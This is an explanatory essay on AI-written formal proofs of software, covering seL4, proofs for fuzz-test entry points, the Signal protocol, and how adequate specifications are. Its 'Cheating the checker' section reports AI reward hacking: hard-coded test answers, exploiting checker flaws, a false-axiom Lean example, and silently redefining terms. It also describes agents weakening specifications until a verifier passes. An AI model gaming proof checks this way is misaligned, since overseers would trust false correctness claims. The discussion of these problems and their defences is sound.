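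A cleverer use of simulation is to get more evidence from each test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) treats a passed driving test as evidence about similar situations, and calculates how many tests would cover the whole range at a chosen level of confidence. Generalizing in this way is plausible for a car that meets another car at 50 or 51 kilometres an hour, but much less plausible for software in general. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a tiny change in a program's input can produce a completely different result. For example, the faulty `largest` gives the right answer for a list containing only 1 but the wrong one for a list containing only −1.

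Staged exposure puts a system into use gradually, because nobody can prove enough about it in advance. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for a new aircraft. Flight tests might provide 1,000 flights, while aircraft of the Airbus A320 series had already made more than 62 million. At the start, regulators need confidence only in the flights that a small fleet will make in its first six months. If nothing goes wrong, those flights become evidence for the next six months and a larger fleet. This evidence comes from real use, which helps with the problem of unrealistic tests. But the first passengers fly when there is less evidence that the aircraft is safe, and software that changes every week may never accumulate enough failure-free use to justify the next stage.

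Proof is the remaining option for the rarest failures and for inputs that an adversary chooses. Because a proof covers every permitted input, it can justify a prior that testing never could. Strigini and Povyakalo illustrate how proof and testing can be combined. Suppose analysis gives 90 percent confidence that an aircraft's software has no catastrophic faults. Few people would accept the risk if the other 10 percent included a chance of failure on one flight in 100. About 300 realistic failure-free flights would give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is lower than that, but the case against very rare failures would still rest on the proof.

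## Machine-checked proofs written by AI

Until recently, few software projects could afford such a proof. The usual example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the part that controls memory and decides which program runs). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) puts the effort of verifying it at 20 person-years, which is between four and five hours of expert work for each of its roughly 8,700 lines of C. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who did the work, reported in 2009 that about nine of those years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The remaining eleven would still be far beyond most budgets.

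AI has quickly changed how much effort a machine-checked proof takes. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert at the verification company Galois found that Claude Code could complete many difficult proof steps alone but still needed a person to manage the whole proof. In October and November 2026, two projects reported that AI agents had written, within weeks, large proofs about widely used software. Anthropic and the company Theorem worked on open-source libraries, and Google DeepMind worked on the Signal messaging protocol.

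### The parts of a software proof

Every such proof starts with a program. Here is the repaired `largest`, written with an explicit position `i` in a list of n numbers:

```
best = numbers[0]
i = 1
while i < n:
    if numbers[i] > best:
        best = numbers[i]
    i = i + 1
```

A program only has an effect when a machine runs it, so a proof also needs a mathematical model of the machine. A simple model is enough for this example. Memory holds the numbers at positions 0 to n − 1, reading any other position counts as a crash, and each line changes `i` or `best` in the obvious way.

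The next step is to write the formal specification, which here is that the program finishes without crashing for every list with at least one number. This is much weaker than requiring the program to return the largest number, but it is still useful because crashes and bad memory reads cause many security holes. It is also close to what Anthropic and Theorem proved.

The proof itself depends on a loop invariant, a condition that holds every time the program reaches the `while` line. The invariant in the earlier argument about `largest` concerned the value of `best`. To rule out a crash, the useful one is

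1 ≤ i ≤ n.

The invariant holds at the start, because i is 1 and n is at least 1. If the program enters the loop, then i < n, so position i is inside the list and the read is safe. Adding 1 leaves i no greater than n, so it still holds. The loop must also end, because n − i is a whole number that falls by 1 on each pass and cannot go below 0.

If the loop condition were `i <= n` instead, the program would read one position past the end of the list on its last pass. In C, that read often returns whatever is in memory, so a test may well pass. The proof would fail because the read requires `i < n`, which the loop condition no longer guarantees.

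In a more realistic model of the compiled program, `i` sits in a register of perhaps 64 bits, which wraps round to 0 when it overflows, so the proof must also show that `i + 1` never wraps. This is easy here because `i` is less than `n` and `n` fits in a register, but a proof about a real program contains thousands of such details.

### Why nobody has to read the proof

The remaining part is the checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from a fixed set of logical rules. Lean and Rocq are proof assistants, which combine a language for writing statements and proofs with a checker of this kind. In Lean, the step that keeps i no greater than n looks like this:

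```
theorem step (i n : Nat) (h : i < n) : i + 1 ≤ n := h
```

The text before `:=` is the statement that for any natural numbers i and n, if i < n (an assumption labelled `h`), then i + 1 ≤ n. The text after `:=` is the proof. Here the assumption alone is enough, because Lean defines i < n as i + 1 ≤ n. If an AI changed the conclusion to `i + 2 ≤ n`, Lean would reject the line. No other proof would work either, unless the checker had a flaw or the author added an extra assumption, because the new statement is false when i is 0 and n is 1.

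Because software checks the proof, people need to read only the statement and the definitions behind it. The proof itself can be repetitive, ugly and full of dead ends. When Claude wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, failed attempts made up about 7 percent of the non-boilerplate lines, according to Anthropic, and this did not harm the result. Unread program code is different because people run it.

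The arrangement also avoids much of the problem of blind spots that AI authors and reviewers share. A proof checker accepts a proof only if it covers every case, regardless of how plausible the code looks or who or what wrote the proof.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

Anthropic and Theorem needed specifications for a large number of programs, and found them in existing fuzz tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project fuzzes open-source libraries through small pieces of code called entry points, which pass the fuzzer's data to the library. An entry point for `largest` might look like this:

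```
def entry_point(data):
    numbers = read_numbers(data)
    r = largest(numbers)
    assert r in numbers
```

A fuzz test implies what should happen on every input, but a fuzzer can only sample them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how the project turned that expectation into a theorem that, for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, whose checker verified them.

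The project covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries and took a few weeks. The proofs totaled about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report from a Russian technology news site. The report also gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 900,000 hours, or about 450 working years, to read all 180 million lines.

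Failed proofs were also useful, because the place where a proof attempt gets stuck often points to the fault in the program, as with `i <= n`. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. They included logic errors as well as memory errors, such as a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. According to Anthropic, some had gone unnoticed for years. Category, which develops the Monad blockchain, also reports that in its own trials formal verification found bugs that leading AI models had missed. Anthropic and Category were describing their own successes, but the result makes sense because a completed proof has to cover every case, including any that a reviewer might overlook.

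Each theorem covers only the code that an entry point reaches and the outcomes that the fuzz test checks, so the results do not show that all 123 libraries are secure. An image library that got every colour wrong would still satisfy its theorem if no assertion checked colour. Where Claude had to patch a bug first, the proof applies only to the patched version. The total of 239 entry points excludes failed attempts. Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets it could not prove, along with proofs for targets that needed no changes, and it has invited others to check the work.

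The model of the machine has further limits. It treats each program as a single thread with a fixed memory budget, and as a static binary, meaning that all the code it uses is in one file. The instructions are for RISC-V, a chip design much less common in phones and servers than ARM or Intel's x86. Compiling the same library for x86 produces different instructions, and the theorem does not automatically apply to them. The theorem is still good evidence about the source code, since a missing bounds check would usually cause problems on any chip.

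### The Signal proof

The Signal protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages, and `libsignal` is its reference implementation. DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs of four security properties. These cover the handshake, in which two people first exchange keys, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps replacing the keys as they talk.

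| Property | What it means for two people exchanging messages |
|---|---|
| Handshake secrecy | An eavesdropper cannot learn the key they agree on when they first connect |
| Authentication | A stranger cannot pass off a message as coming from one of them |
| Forward secrecy | Someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages |
| Post-compromise security | After a theft of keys, later messages become secret again once fresh keys replace the stolen ones |

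These proofs assume that the underlying ciphers are secure. Cryptographers have two main ways of making that assumption, and DeepMind used both. A symbolic proof treats encryption as perfect, so an attacker can copy, delay and recombine messages but can never decrypt one without the exact key. A computational proof models the attacker as an algorithm with limited computing power and shows that breaking the protocol would require breaking one of its cryptographic building blocks.

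EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. The handshake's protection against a future quantum computer, the newest part of Signal's security, has only a symbolic proof, which is more idealised. All the theorems assume that the ciphers are secure, so they would remain true even if someone broke the ciphers and could read the messages.

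DeepMind verified a small command-line tool, linked with `libsignal`, that sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages. The proof leaves out key generation, which is a serious omission. If a faulty random-number generator produced only a million different keys, an attacker could try them all without contradicting any theorem. The proof also leaves out group chats and the phone apps. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe these as the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation, in this case `libsignal`.

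Published figures for the length of the proof differ. The announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives over three million lines in its attached summary but over six million in its body, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. The technical paper gives about 6.5 million, which is the figure to use. The three-million figure is probably an earlier count that nobody updated.

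Researchers and AI models together translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications. People concentrated on these specifications, which are much shorter than the proof, and experts reviewed every one. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and machine model, or 0.4 percent of its own length. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read those lines in 130 hours, compared with 32,500 hours for the proof. Careful reading would take longer, because formal definitions are denser than ordinary code.

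Agents also audited the finished work and flagged about 1 percent of it for people to review. If this means 1 percent of the proof, people would have about 65,000 more lines to read, which would take about 325 hours. A small team could do that within the project's four weeks. But agents chose the lines, and if they misunderstood a definition when they wrote it, they might not flag it later. Having people also check a random sample of the rest would make the audit more convincing.

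The analysis found no new vulnerabilities in Signal. A method that approved everything would give the same result, so the team put two old bugs back into test versions of the program. For each bug, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the program violated a security theorem. Such a proof is much better evidence of a flaw than a failed attempt to prove the program secure, which could mean only that the agents gave up. However, a test on two known bugs is small and gives little evidence of how well the method would detect new kinds of faults.

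### Proofs about compiled code

Both projects proved facts about compiled programs, although source code is shorter and easier to follow. A compiler translates source code into the instructions that a chip runs, and it can introduce faults. C also leaves the result of some operations undefined, so two correct compilers may turn the same source code into programs that behave differently. A proof about the compiled program avoids both problems because it applies to the instructions themselves. It also works on existing software, without anyone having to rewrite it in a language designed for verification.

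Proofs about source code often depend on a translation of the code into a proof language. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents translated 4,071 functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean line by line and proved facts about the translations. The agents also compared each translation with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. But if a translation differs from the original on an untested input, a theorem about the translation may not hold for Python.

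Anthropic and Theorem met the same difficulty in a side project, a new interpreter for part of Python with a proof that it follows a formal definition of the language. To check whether that definition matched real Python, they ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases. According to OpenNET, the remaining programs, about 850, were all known edge cases.

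Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues note in *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* that low-level verification reduces the amount of software people must trust, but that verifying machine code against a realistic model is hard. One line of C can become a dozen instructions, and a proof has to track every register they use. This was usually too tedious for human experts to attempt on a large scale, but AI agents can do it, even when it takes 33 lines of proof per instruction.

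The compiler drops out of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. Several other things stay in it, besides the specification:

| Trusted part | An error that the proof would not reveal | A way to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine model | The model gives the wrong result for a rare instruction | Run the same instructions on the model and on a real chip |
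| Operating-system model | Linux returns part of a file where the model assumes all of it | Compare the model with real Linux |
| Hardware | A faulty memory chip changes a stored number | Use memory that detects and corrects errors |
| Checker | The checker accepts an invalid step | Check the proof again with a separately written checker |

A model can also be accurate but incomplete. An attacker can sometimes work out a secret key by measuring how long a program takes to use it. A proof based on a model that omits timing cannot rule out this attack, even if every instruction in the model gives the right result.

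lean-zip, an AI-written Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, shows how a fault in the trusted base can matter. Its main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than 1 GiB and then decompressing it gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing lean-zip revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory while a Lean program runs. The theorem was still true, because it described the Lean program and assumed that the runtime worked correctly. A proof about the compiled program would have had to include the runtime's instructions, and would probably have failed at the overflow.

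### Cheating the checker

Flaws in proof checkers used to be a fairly small worry. *Coq Coq Correct!*, by Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, noted that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq (now Rocq). But a mathematician was unlikely to stumble on such a bug and prove something false by accident. Some coding agents, however, hard-code answers to pass tests. Similarly, if training rewards an AI for proofs that the checker accepts, the AI can earn the reward by exploiting a flaw in the checker. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* makes this objection to using proof assistants for AI safety. Proof assistants are attractive because they provide an easy-to-obtain signal that spares people from auditing every output, but this works only if an AI cannot fake the signal.

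Most of the ways to cheat do not need a bug. Lean lets an author declare an axiom, a statement that it accepts without proof, and a false axiom makes everything provable:

```
axiom cheat : False
theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := cheat.elim
```

Lean accepts both lines. The defence is to have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. The Fermat proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

A change to the meaning of the statement is harder to spot. An agent could redefine "largest" somewhere in a million lines so that any number qualifies, and the final theorem would look unchanged. Lean files can also contain code that runs while Lean processes the file, and malicious code could try to add a theorem without sending it through the checker.

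Lean's comparator guards against all of these. A person supplies a trusted file with the statement and its definitions, and the AI supplies a separate file with the proof. The tool confirms that the statement and everything it depends on are the same in both files, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It then runs the checker on an exported copy of the proof, outside the environment where the AI's code ran. Anthropic used a comparator to confirm that its Fermat theorem matched the version in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. The cryptography company Axiom uses one to guard against reward hacking by its proof-writing agent. Its engineers still review the specification and the translation of the program into Lean, because the comparator does not check either.

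Someone has to supply that trusted statement. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 38 of 290 machine-checked files contained valid proofs but did not state the theorem that the paper claimed.

Even after all this, the checker itself could have a bug, and the best defence is to use several checkers. Six checkers accepted Claude's 17.4-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to doubt that the six are fully independent, since programmers working from the same description of Lean's rules may misread the same passage. Still, an invalid proof would have to exploit a flaw common to all six, which is much harder than exploiting a flaw in one. Rocq, which Anthropic and Theorem used, has a separate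 checking program and a command that lists a proof's assumptions.

### Programs with several threads

The invariant for `largest` depends on nothing else changing the list. Suppose a second thread, another part of the program running at the same time, removes a number after the first thread checks `i < n` but before it reads position `i`. The read may then go past the end of the list, and the earlier proof no longer applies.

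Trying every order of events is impractical for all but tiny programs. Two threads of 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and two threads of 50 steps each in about 10^29. A proof instead needs invariants that hold whatever the other thread does. Programmers often ensure this with a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. The proof then has to show that every thread takes the lock before touching the list, including threads in parts of the program that seem unrelated to it.

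Proofs about compiled code can cover concurrency. One proof about xv6, a small teaching operating system, covers interrupts, task switching and the locks themselves. But concurrency adds a lot to the model and the proof, which helps explain why Anthropic and Theorem kept to single-threaded programs.

A less demanding approach is to look for concurrency faults in a simplified model of the software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked an AI model to formalise one of the company's software toolkits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on the order of events). Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome the result as bug-finding but argue that it does not show whether the code is correct, because the simplified model may omit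 the detail that causes the next race condition.

### Keeping proofs up to date

A proof about a compiled program applies only to that exact file. Compiling the same source code with a new version of the compiler can produce a different file, which the proof doesn't cover.

Klein and colleagues found that the effort needed to update the proof of the seL4 kernel depended heavily on the kind of change. They needed less than a week after adding a simple new operation, but one and a half to two person-years after a large addition that affected many parts of the kernel. When a change requires that much work, a team has good reason to stop improving its software once the proof is finished.

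AI should greatly reduce the work of updating proofs when code changes, because most changes affect the proof but not the theorem. The statement that a program never crashes on inputs under 64 MB stays the same when someone reorganises the code, so people do not have to review it again. Agents can redo the proof while the team works on something else. Running the checker after a change immediately shows whether the old proof still holds, whereas with failure-free testing the team is unsure how much of the old evidence still counts.

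The computation still costs money. The Fermat proof took about six billion output tokens, the units of text that a model generates, which would cost $60,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million. Most of a program's proof should survive a small change to the program, so routine repairs should cost far less, but a team that releases several versions a day would also need them to be quick. A proof with few visible errors can still need a lot of work. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that the work left in a proof grows faster than the number of errors still showing.

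Proofs can also make it safer to speed up a program. Many languages check every time a program reads a list that the position is valid, which takes a little time on each pass through a loop. If the program comes with a proof that i < n, the check is unnecessary, and Lean leaves it out. Larger improvements work in a similar way. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, from an investment firm, points out that a proof can show that an optimised program keeps the properties of the original. A team could write a slow version of `largest` that anyone can follow, then require a proof of

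fast_largest(numbers) = largest(numbers) for every non-empty list.

People would review the slow version once, and agents could rewrite the fast one any number of times. Differential testing also compares the two versions, but only on the lists that someone tries.

In lean-zip, a theorem states that decompressing compressed data returns the original. An agent can replace a simple compression routine with a faster one that is much harder to read, and if the theorem still holds, users will get their data back. The theorem would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that work only with each other, so lean-zip has to pass zlib's ordinary tests as well. The theorem doesn't cover speed, which has to be measured.

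## Whether the specification says what was meant

A theorem can also leave out the very thing a program is for. This program is supposed to return the largest number in a list. It is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method Largest(numbers: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |numbers| > 0
  ensures r >= 0
{
  r := 0;
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which defines the inputs the program has to handle, and it excludes the empty list. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, and any result that is not negative satisfies it. The program always returns 0, so Dafny accepts it. The proof is valid, but 0 is the wrong answer for the list 5, 3 and 7. This is a vacuous proof, which the checker accepts even though it gives no useful information about the intended behaviour.

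The same postcondition also rejects correct programs. A correct program returns −2 for the list −5 and −2, so it would fail verification, while the faulty `largest` that starts `best` at 0 would pass. An agent told to keep editing until the verifier accepts the program could turn the correct version into the faulty one.

A precondition that no input meets is just as bad. Tolmach and Klaus, in the article that discusses Cherny's result, retell a case in which an AI model had to formalise a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 5 × 9 = 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem covers no cases and the false step becomes provable.

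### Three questions about a verified program

Developers of AI systems that write verified code often report a single figure, the share of programs that the verifier accepts. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that this runs together three questions:

| Question | How to check | A failure in the `largest` example |
|---|---|---|
| Did the checker accept the proof? | Run the verifier | The loop may read past the end of the list |
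| Does the proof refer to the specification? | Search the postconditions for a name that the specification defines | The program has no postcondition |
| Does the specification capture the requirement? | Try it on right and wrong outputs | The specification only requires r ≥ 0 |

One experiment reproduced an earlier system, in which a model writes Dafny code and a compiler translates it into Python, to test how often accepted programs have a postcondition that refers to a named definition in the specification. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but only 1.9 percent of those accepted had such a postcondition. On two other sets of problems, the share was 2.7 and 2.3 percent.

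Vempaty and colleagues note that a missing reference does not show that a proof is empty. A postcondition such as r = 2x, written directly into the program, is meaningful even though it refers to no named definition. Conversely, a named definition that is always true would pass the search despite being meaningless. It is more telling that 94.7 percent of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition at all. Dafny had proved some things about these programs, such as that they finish, but nothing about their answers.

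The worked example in the prompt had no postcondition either, only a list of expected results that Dafny assumes during the proof and checks when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation, but their comparisons do not rule out others, such as the model's own ability. The code itself was mostly fine, since 92.6 percent of all attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests, but the proofs added little evidence of this.

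Vempaty and colleagues then looked at their own system, which rejects any component whose proof does not refer to the specification. On a set of Rust exercises, 11.5 percent of the 1,080 fully verified programs failed hidden tests. On competition problems from the *VeriContest* benchmark (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), 14.8 percent of the 1,545 fully verified programs failed. An inadequate specification is the obvious explanation, but errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests could also explain some of these failures.

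The hidden tests probably understate the problem with specifications. Of the 1,316 verified competition programs that passed them, only 535 also passed VeriContest's checks on the specification. So a correct program can have a faulty specification, which does no harm until an agent rewrites the program and relies on the specification to catch its mistakes.

### How often models get everything right

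To turn an ordinary request into verified software, a model has to produce a specification, a program and a proof. Two benchmarks measure each step separately. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has 189 small tasks in Lean, and *VeriContest* has 1,006 competition problems for Verus, a verifier for Rust. The proof was at first the hardest part by far in both.

That changed within months. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated VeriContest's programs and specifications into Lean and had agents write only the proofs. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained two fairly small open models to write specifications. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process on 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python, with each model working from its own specification.

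| What the model had to produce | Benchmark | Model | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | VERINA | o3 | 4.9 |
| Proof | VeriContest | GPT-5.5 | 13.8 |
| Proof, with retries | VeriContest, in Lean | Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 |
| Specification | VERINA | o3 | 52.3 |
| Specification | VeriContest | GPT-5.5 | 57.2 |
| Specification | VERINA | AuXSpec-27B | 84.5 |
| All three | VeriContest | GPT-5.5 | 6.8 |
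| Specification, program and proof, with repairs | Qian and colleagues' 400 problems | Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5 |

The jump to 100 percent comes from a newer model and retries as well as the switch to Lean. In the original Verus format, Claude Opus 5.5 proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, with up to ten attempts at each. The Lean proofs cost a median of $1.20. Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, which verifies code for customers. They leave open how much of this applies to that work, where someone has to write the specification from scratch.

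GPT-5.5 wrote correct specifications for at most 57 percent of VeriContest tasks, so even perfect proofs could not have raised its end-to-end score above that. Newer models write better specifications. Claude Opus 5 reached 77.8 percent on VERINA in Wang and colleagues' tests, though none of these studies measured specification writing by models released in the last few months. The benchmark tasks are far easier to specify than most software, since each comes with a clear written description of a single function.

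Qian and colleagues had models write a specification and then make one attempt at the program. On average, the verifier accepted 71 percent of the programs, but only about 44 percent were accepted and had a complete specification. More than a third of the accepted programs had therefore been verified against an incomplete specification. Repairing the programs did not help much with this. In C, repairs raised the number of DeepSeek V3.2's programs that passed verification from 34 to 60 out of 100, but the number that also had a complete specification rose only from 8 to 11.

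More complete specifications can lower the share of programs that pass verification. When Kimi-K2.7-Code first had to list every requirement, the average share of requirements covered by its Rust specifications rose from 70 to 76 percent, but the number of programs that passed verification fell from 91 to 60. A fuller specification is usually harder to satisfy, so a team that judges its agents by the share of verified programs rewards them for writing incomplete specifications.

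### Trying a specification on right and wrong answers

The most direct way to check a specification is to run it. It should accept every valid input and correct output, and reject the rest. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate this with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, and returns −1 if the number is absent:

| Mistake in the specification | Example that exposes it |
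|---|---|
| Each number must be larger than the one before | It rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
| The list can be in any order | It accepts the invalid list 3, 2, 3 |
| The answer must be a position in the list | It rejects −1 when the program looks for 24, which is absent |
| The number must be at the given position | It accepts position 3 for the number 20, which first appears at position 1 |

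The benchmark takes many of its bad examples from Codeforces, a competition site where people write inputs to break one another's programs. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted everything they should on 76.6 percent of the tasks, but that share fell to 57.8 percent when the specifications also had to reject every bad example. The model wrote correct programs for 153 of the 187 problems whose specifications it got wrong.

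Running a specification also finds mistakes that experts miss. After human experts had reviewed VeriContest's postconditions, Xie and colleagues ran them on wrong outputs and found 60 incomplete postconditions. One, for a program that returns the first and last positions of a number, accepted −9 and −8 as the output.

Some specifications cannot be run because they state a condition on infinitely many numbers, and a computer cannot try them all. Xie and colleagues could convert 85 percent of their postconditions into runnable programs. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing each postcondition with a runnable version and proving that the two agree.

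Examples still cover only some of the cases. When Wang and colleagues had experts read 100 specifications that had passed the automatic checks, 10 were wrong, all because they allowed inputs that the task excludes, such as numbers outside the stated range. This mistake is fairly safe because the program then has to work on more inputs than necessary, but it may make the proof harder or impossible.

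Mutating a correct program can produce many wrong outputs for testing a specification. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) makes a small change to a correct program, such as replacing `and` with `or`, and keeps any output that differs from the original's. *SpecRL* (2026) instead uses an AI model to generate plausible wrong outputs, and scores a specification by the share it rejects. Suppose a program should return r, the largest number in a list. The list is 5, 3 and 7, and the wrong outputs are −1, 0, 5 and 8. The postcondition r ≥ 0 rejects one of the four. "No number in the list is larger than r" rejects three but accepts 8. Adding "r is in the list" raises the score to four out of four.

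Testers can mutate the specification too. If they delete one of its conditions and every example gives the same result as before, either the condition is redundant or the examples do not test it.

A perfect score means only that the specification rejects these particular mistakes, so *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) treats its own mutation score as a proxy for completeness. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) points out that mutation can also penalise a good specification when a task has several right answers. For example, if a program must return the position of a largest number in the list 7, 3 and 7, both 0 and 2 are correct, but a specification that accepts both would score lower.

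Deriving a specification from a program that may be faulty is risky. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines models given both a written requirement and an incorrect program. Only about a quarter of the incorrect programs received a well-formed specification that was consistent with the requirement. The models more often wrote a specification that matched the faulty program than one that was merely too weak. For the faulty `largest`, a matching specification might be "return the largest number or 0, whichever is greater", which the program fully satisfies.

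### Proving consequences and comparing versions

A good specification should have consequences that people can predict and a prover can check for every input. For `largest`, one consequence is that each list has only one right answer. Suppose r and s both satisfy the full postcondition. Since s is in the list, s ≤ r, and since r is in the list, r ≤ s, so r = s. The postcondition r ≥ 0 fails this check because both 0 and 1 satisfy it. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a system that automatically searches for a second answer, assuming that each input has exactly one intended output. Another consequence is that at least one input meets the precondition. Checking this would have exposed the false step about 3^x = 5.

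This method cannot find a mistake that leaves the chosen consequences true. For example, "Return the smallest number in the list" also has exactly one answer. Tolmach and Klaus describe a more realistic failure, in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how Etcd, a widely used data store, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned something very close to the appendix of the paper that introduced the underlying algorithm. It passed every check because the published algorithm has the expected properties, but it had little to do with Etcd's code.

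Separate agents can also help check the specification. One agent might translate it back into ordinary language without seeing the original request. If the request was "return the largest number" and the translation is "the result is not negative", most people would notice the difference. Alternatively, two agents might each formalise the request, and a prover would then try to show that their versions are equivalent. If it fails, it may be able to produce an input on which they differ, such as an empty list.

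This check fails if both agents misread the request in the same way. Wang and colleagues had a person read the specifications of 300 problems for which they had proofs that the two versions of each postcondition agreed. The reading and the proof attempts together revealed 14 specifications with errors. The reader found nine that the proof attempts missed, and in all nine the two versions contained the same mistake. One version was written to match the other, so two independent agents might share fewer mistakes.

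An AI judge cannot reliably replace the human reader. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own faulty specifications and passed 49.

The human reader missed errors too. Of the other five errors, the proof attempts found all five and the reader found three. In one that the reader missed, Lean grouped the parts of a formula differently from how a person would naturally read them, so the specification rejected every possible output even though it looked right.

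### Showing people examples

Only the people who want the software can settle what they meant, and most of them cannot read formal logic, but they can judge well-chosen examples. Suppose someone wants a program that returns the largest number in a list, and the specification requires only that the result r satisfy r ≥ 0. They will approve the specification if they see only that it accepts 7 for the list 5, 3 and 7, but not if they see that it also accepts 0. So an agent should look for odd-seeming outputs that the specification accepts, or for cases where two plausible specifications disagree, and ask about those.

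People may not know what they want the specification to say. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* describes typical conversations with the company's clients. When Galois asks whether the specification should allow some behaviour, a client says that they have never thought about the situation. When it asks about a mismatch between the system and its documents, a client says that the mismatch doesn't matter, or that the system changed six months ago. These answers are useful, but specifying a large system takes a lot of them.

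Some evidence suggests that trained people find AI-written specifications readable. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students who had studied the specification language rated 70 pairs of programs and specifications. They gave SpecSyn's specifications about the same marks for clarity and accuracy as the reference versions. But high ratings do not show that the students would have noticed a condition missing from a specification.

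### Are specifications easier to review than code?

Having to check the specification this carefully raises the question of what people gain by not reading the code. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about AI-written proofs but argues that people still have to review the definitions and the rest of the trusted base, and that this is now the hard part. Anyone can check a bug report by trying the one case it describes, but a proof makes a claim about every case, and a mistake in any definition can undermine it.

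Keles also argues that people lost a reason to trust verified software when proofs became easy to produce. When a proof took years, people assumed that researchers would not spend that long on something trivial. Other experts also reviewed the work and built on it, and even then the verified systems had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of software tenfold and the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than those experts can examine. Keles would like people to name the properties that someone has proved instead of calling software formally verified.

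Tolmach and Klaus agree that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck, but they consider this an engineering problem that experts know how to solve. For example, before proving anything about a queue shared by several threads, someone has to decide whether the goal is to prevent memory errors, keep items in order or ensure that threads never block one another, and whether to allow for the computer running out of memory. Experts spent years on such decisions for seL4 before the proof was useful. Tolmach and Klaus's employer, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of work, so it benefits if customers believe that specifications need experts, but much of the evidence they cite for AI's mistakes comes from outside researchers.

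The case for reviewing specifications is that they can be shorter than code, change less often and apply to many programs. How much shorter they are depends heavily on the task. In VERINA, the median program has 9 lines and the median specification has 4. In VeriContest, which has harder problems, the medians are 33 and 26, so a reviewer who read only the specification would read about a fifth fewer lines.

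Some specifications are nearly second programs. For example, one VeriContest problem is to reverse the digits of a number. The restated specification in Serbanuta and colleagues' paper defines the right answer with a function that removes one digit at a time, much as the program does. A reviewer needs similar skills to read either, and a specification that uses the same method as the program may repeat its mistakes. Wang and colleagues reject such specifications unless the task prescribes the steps.

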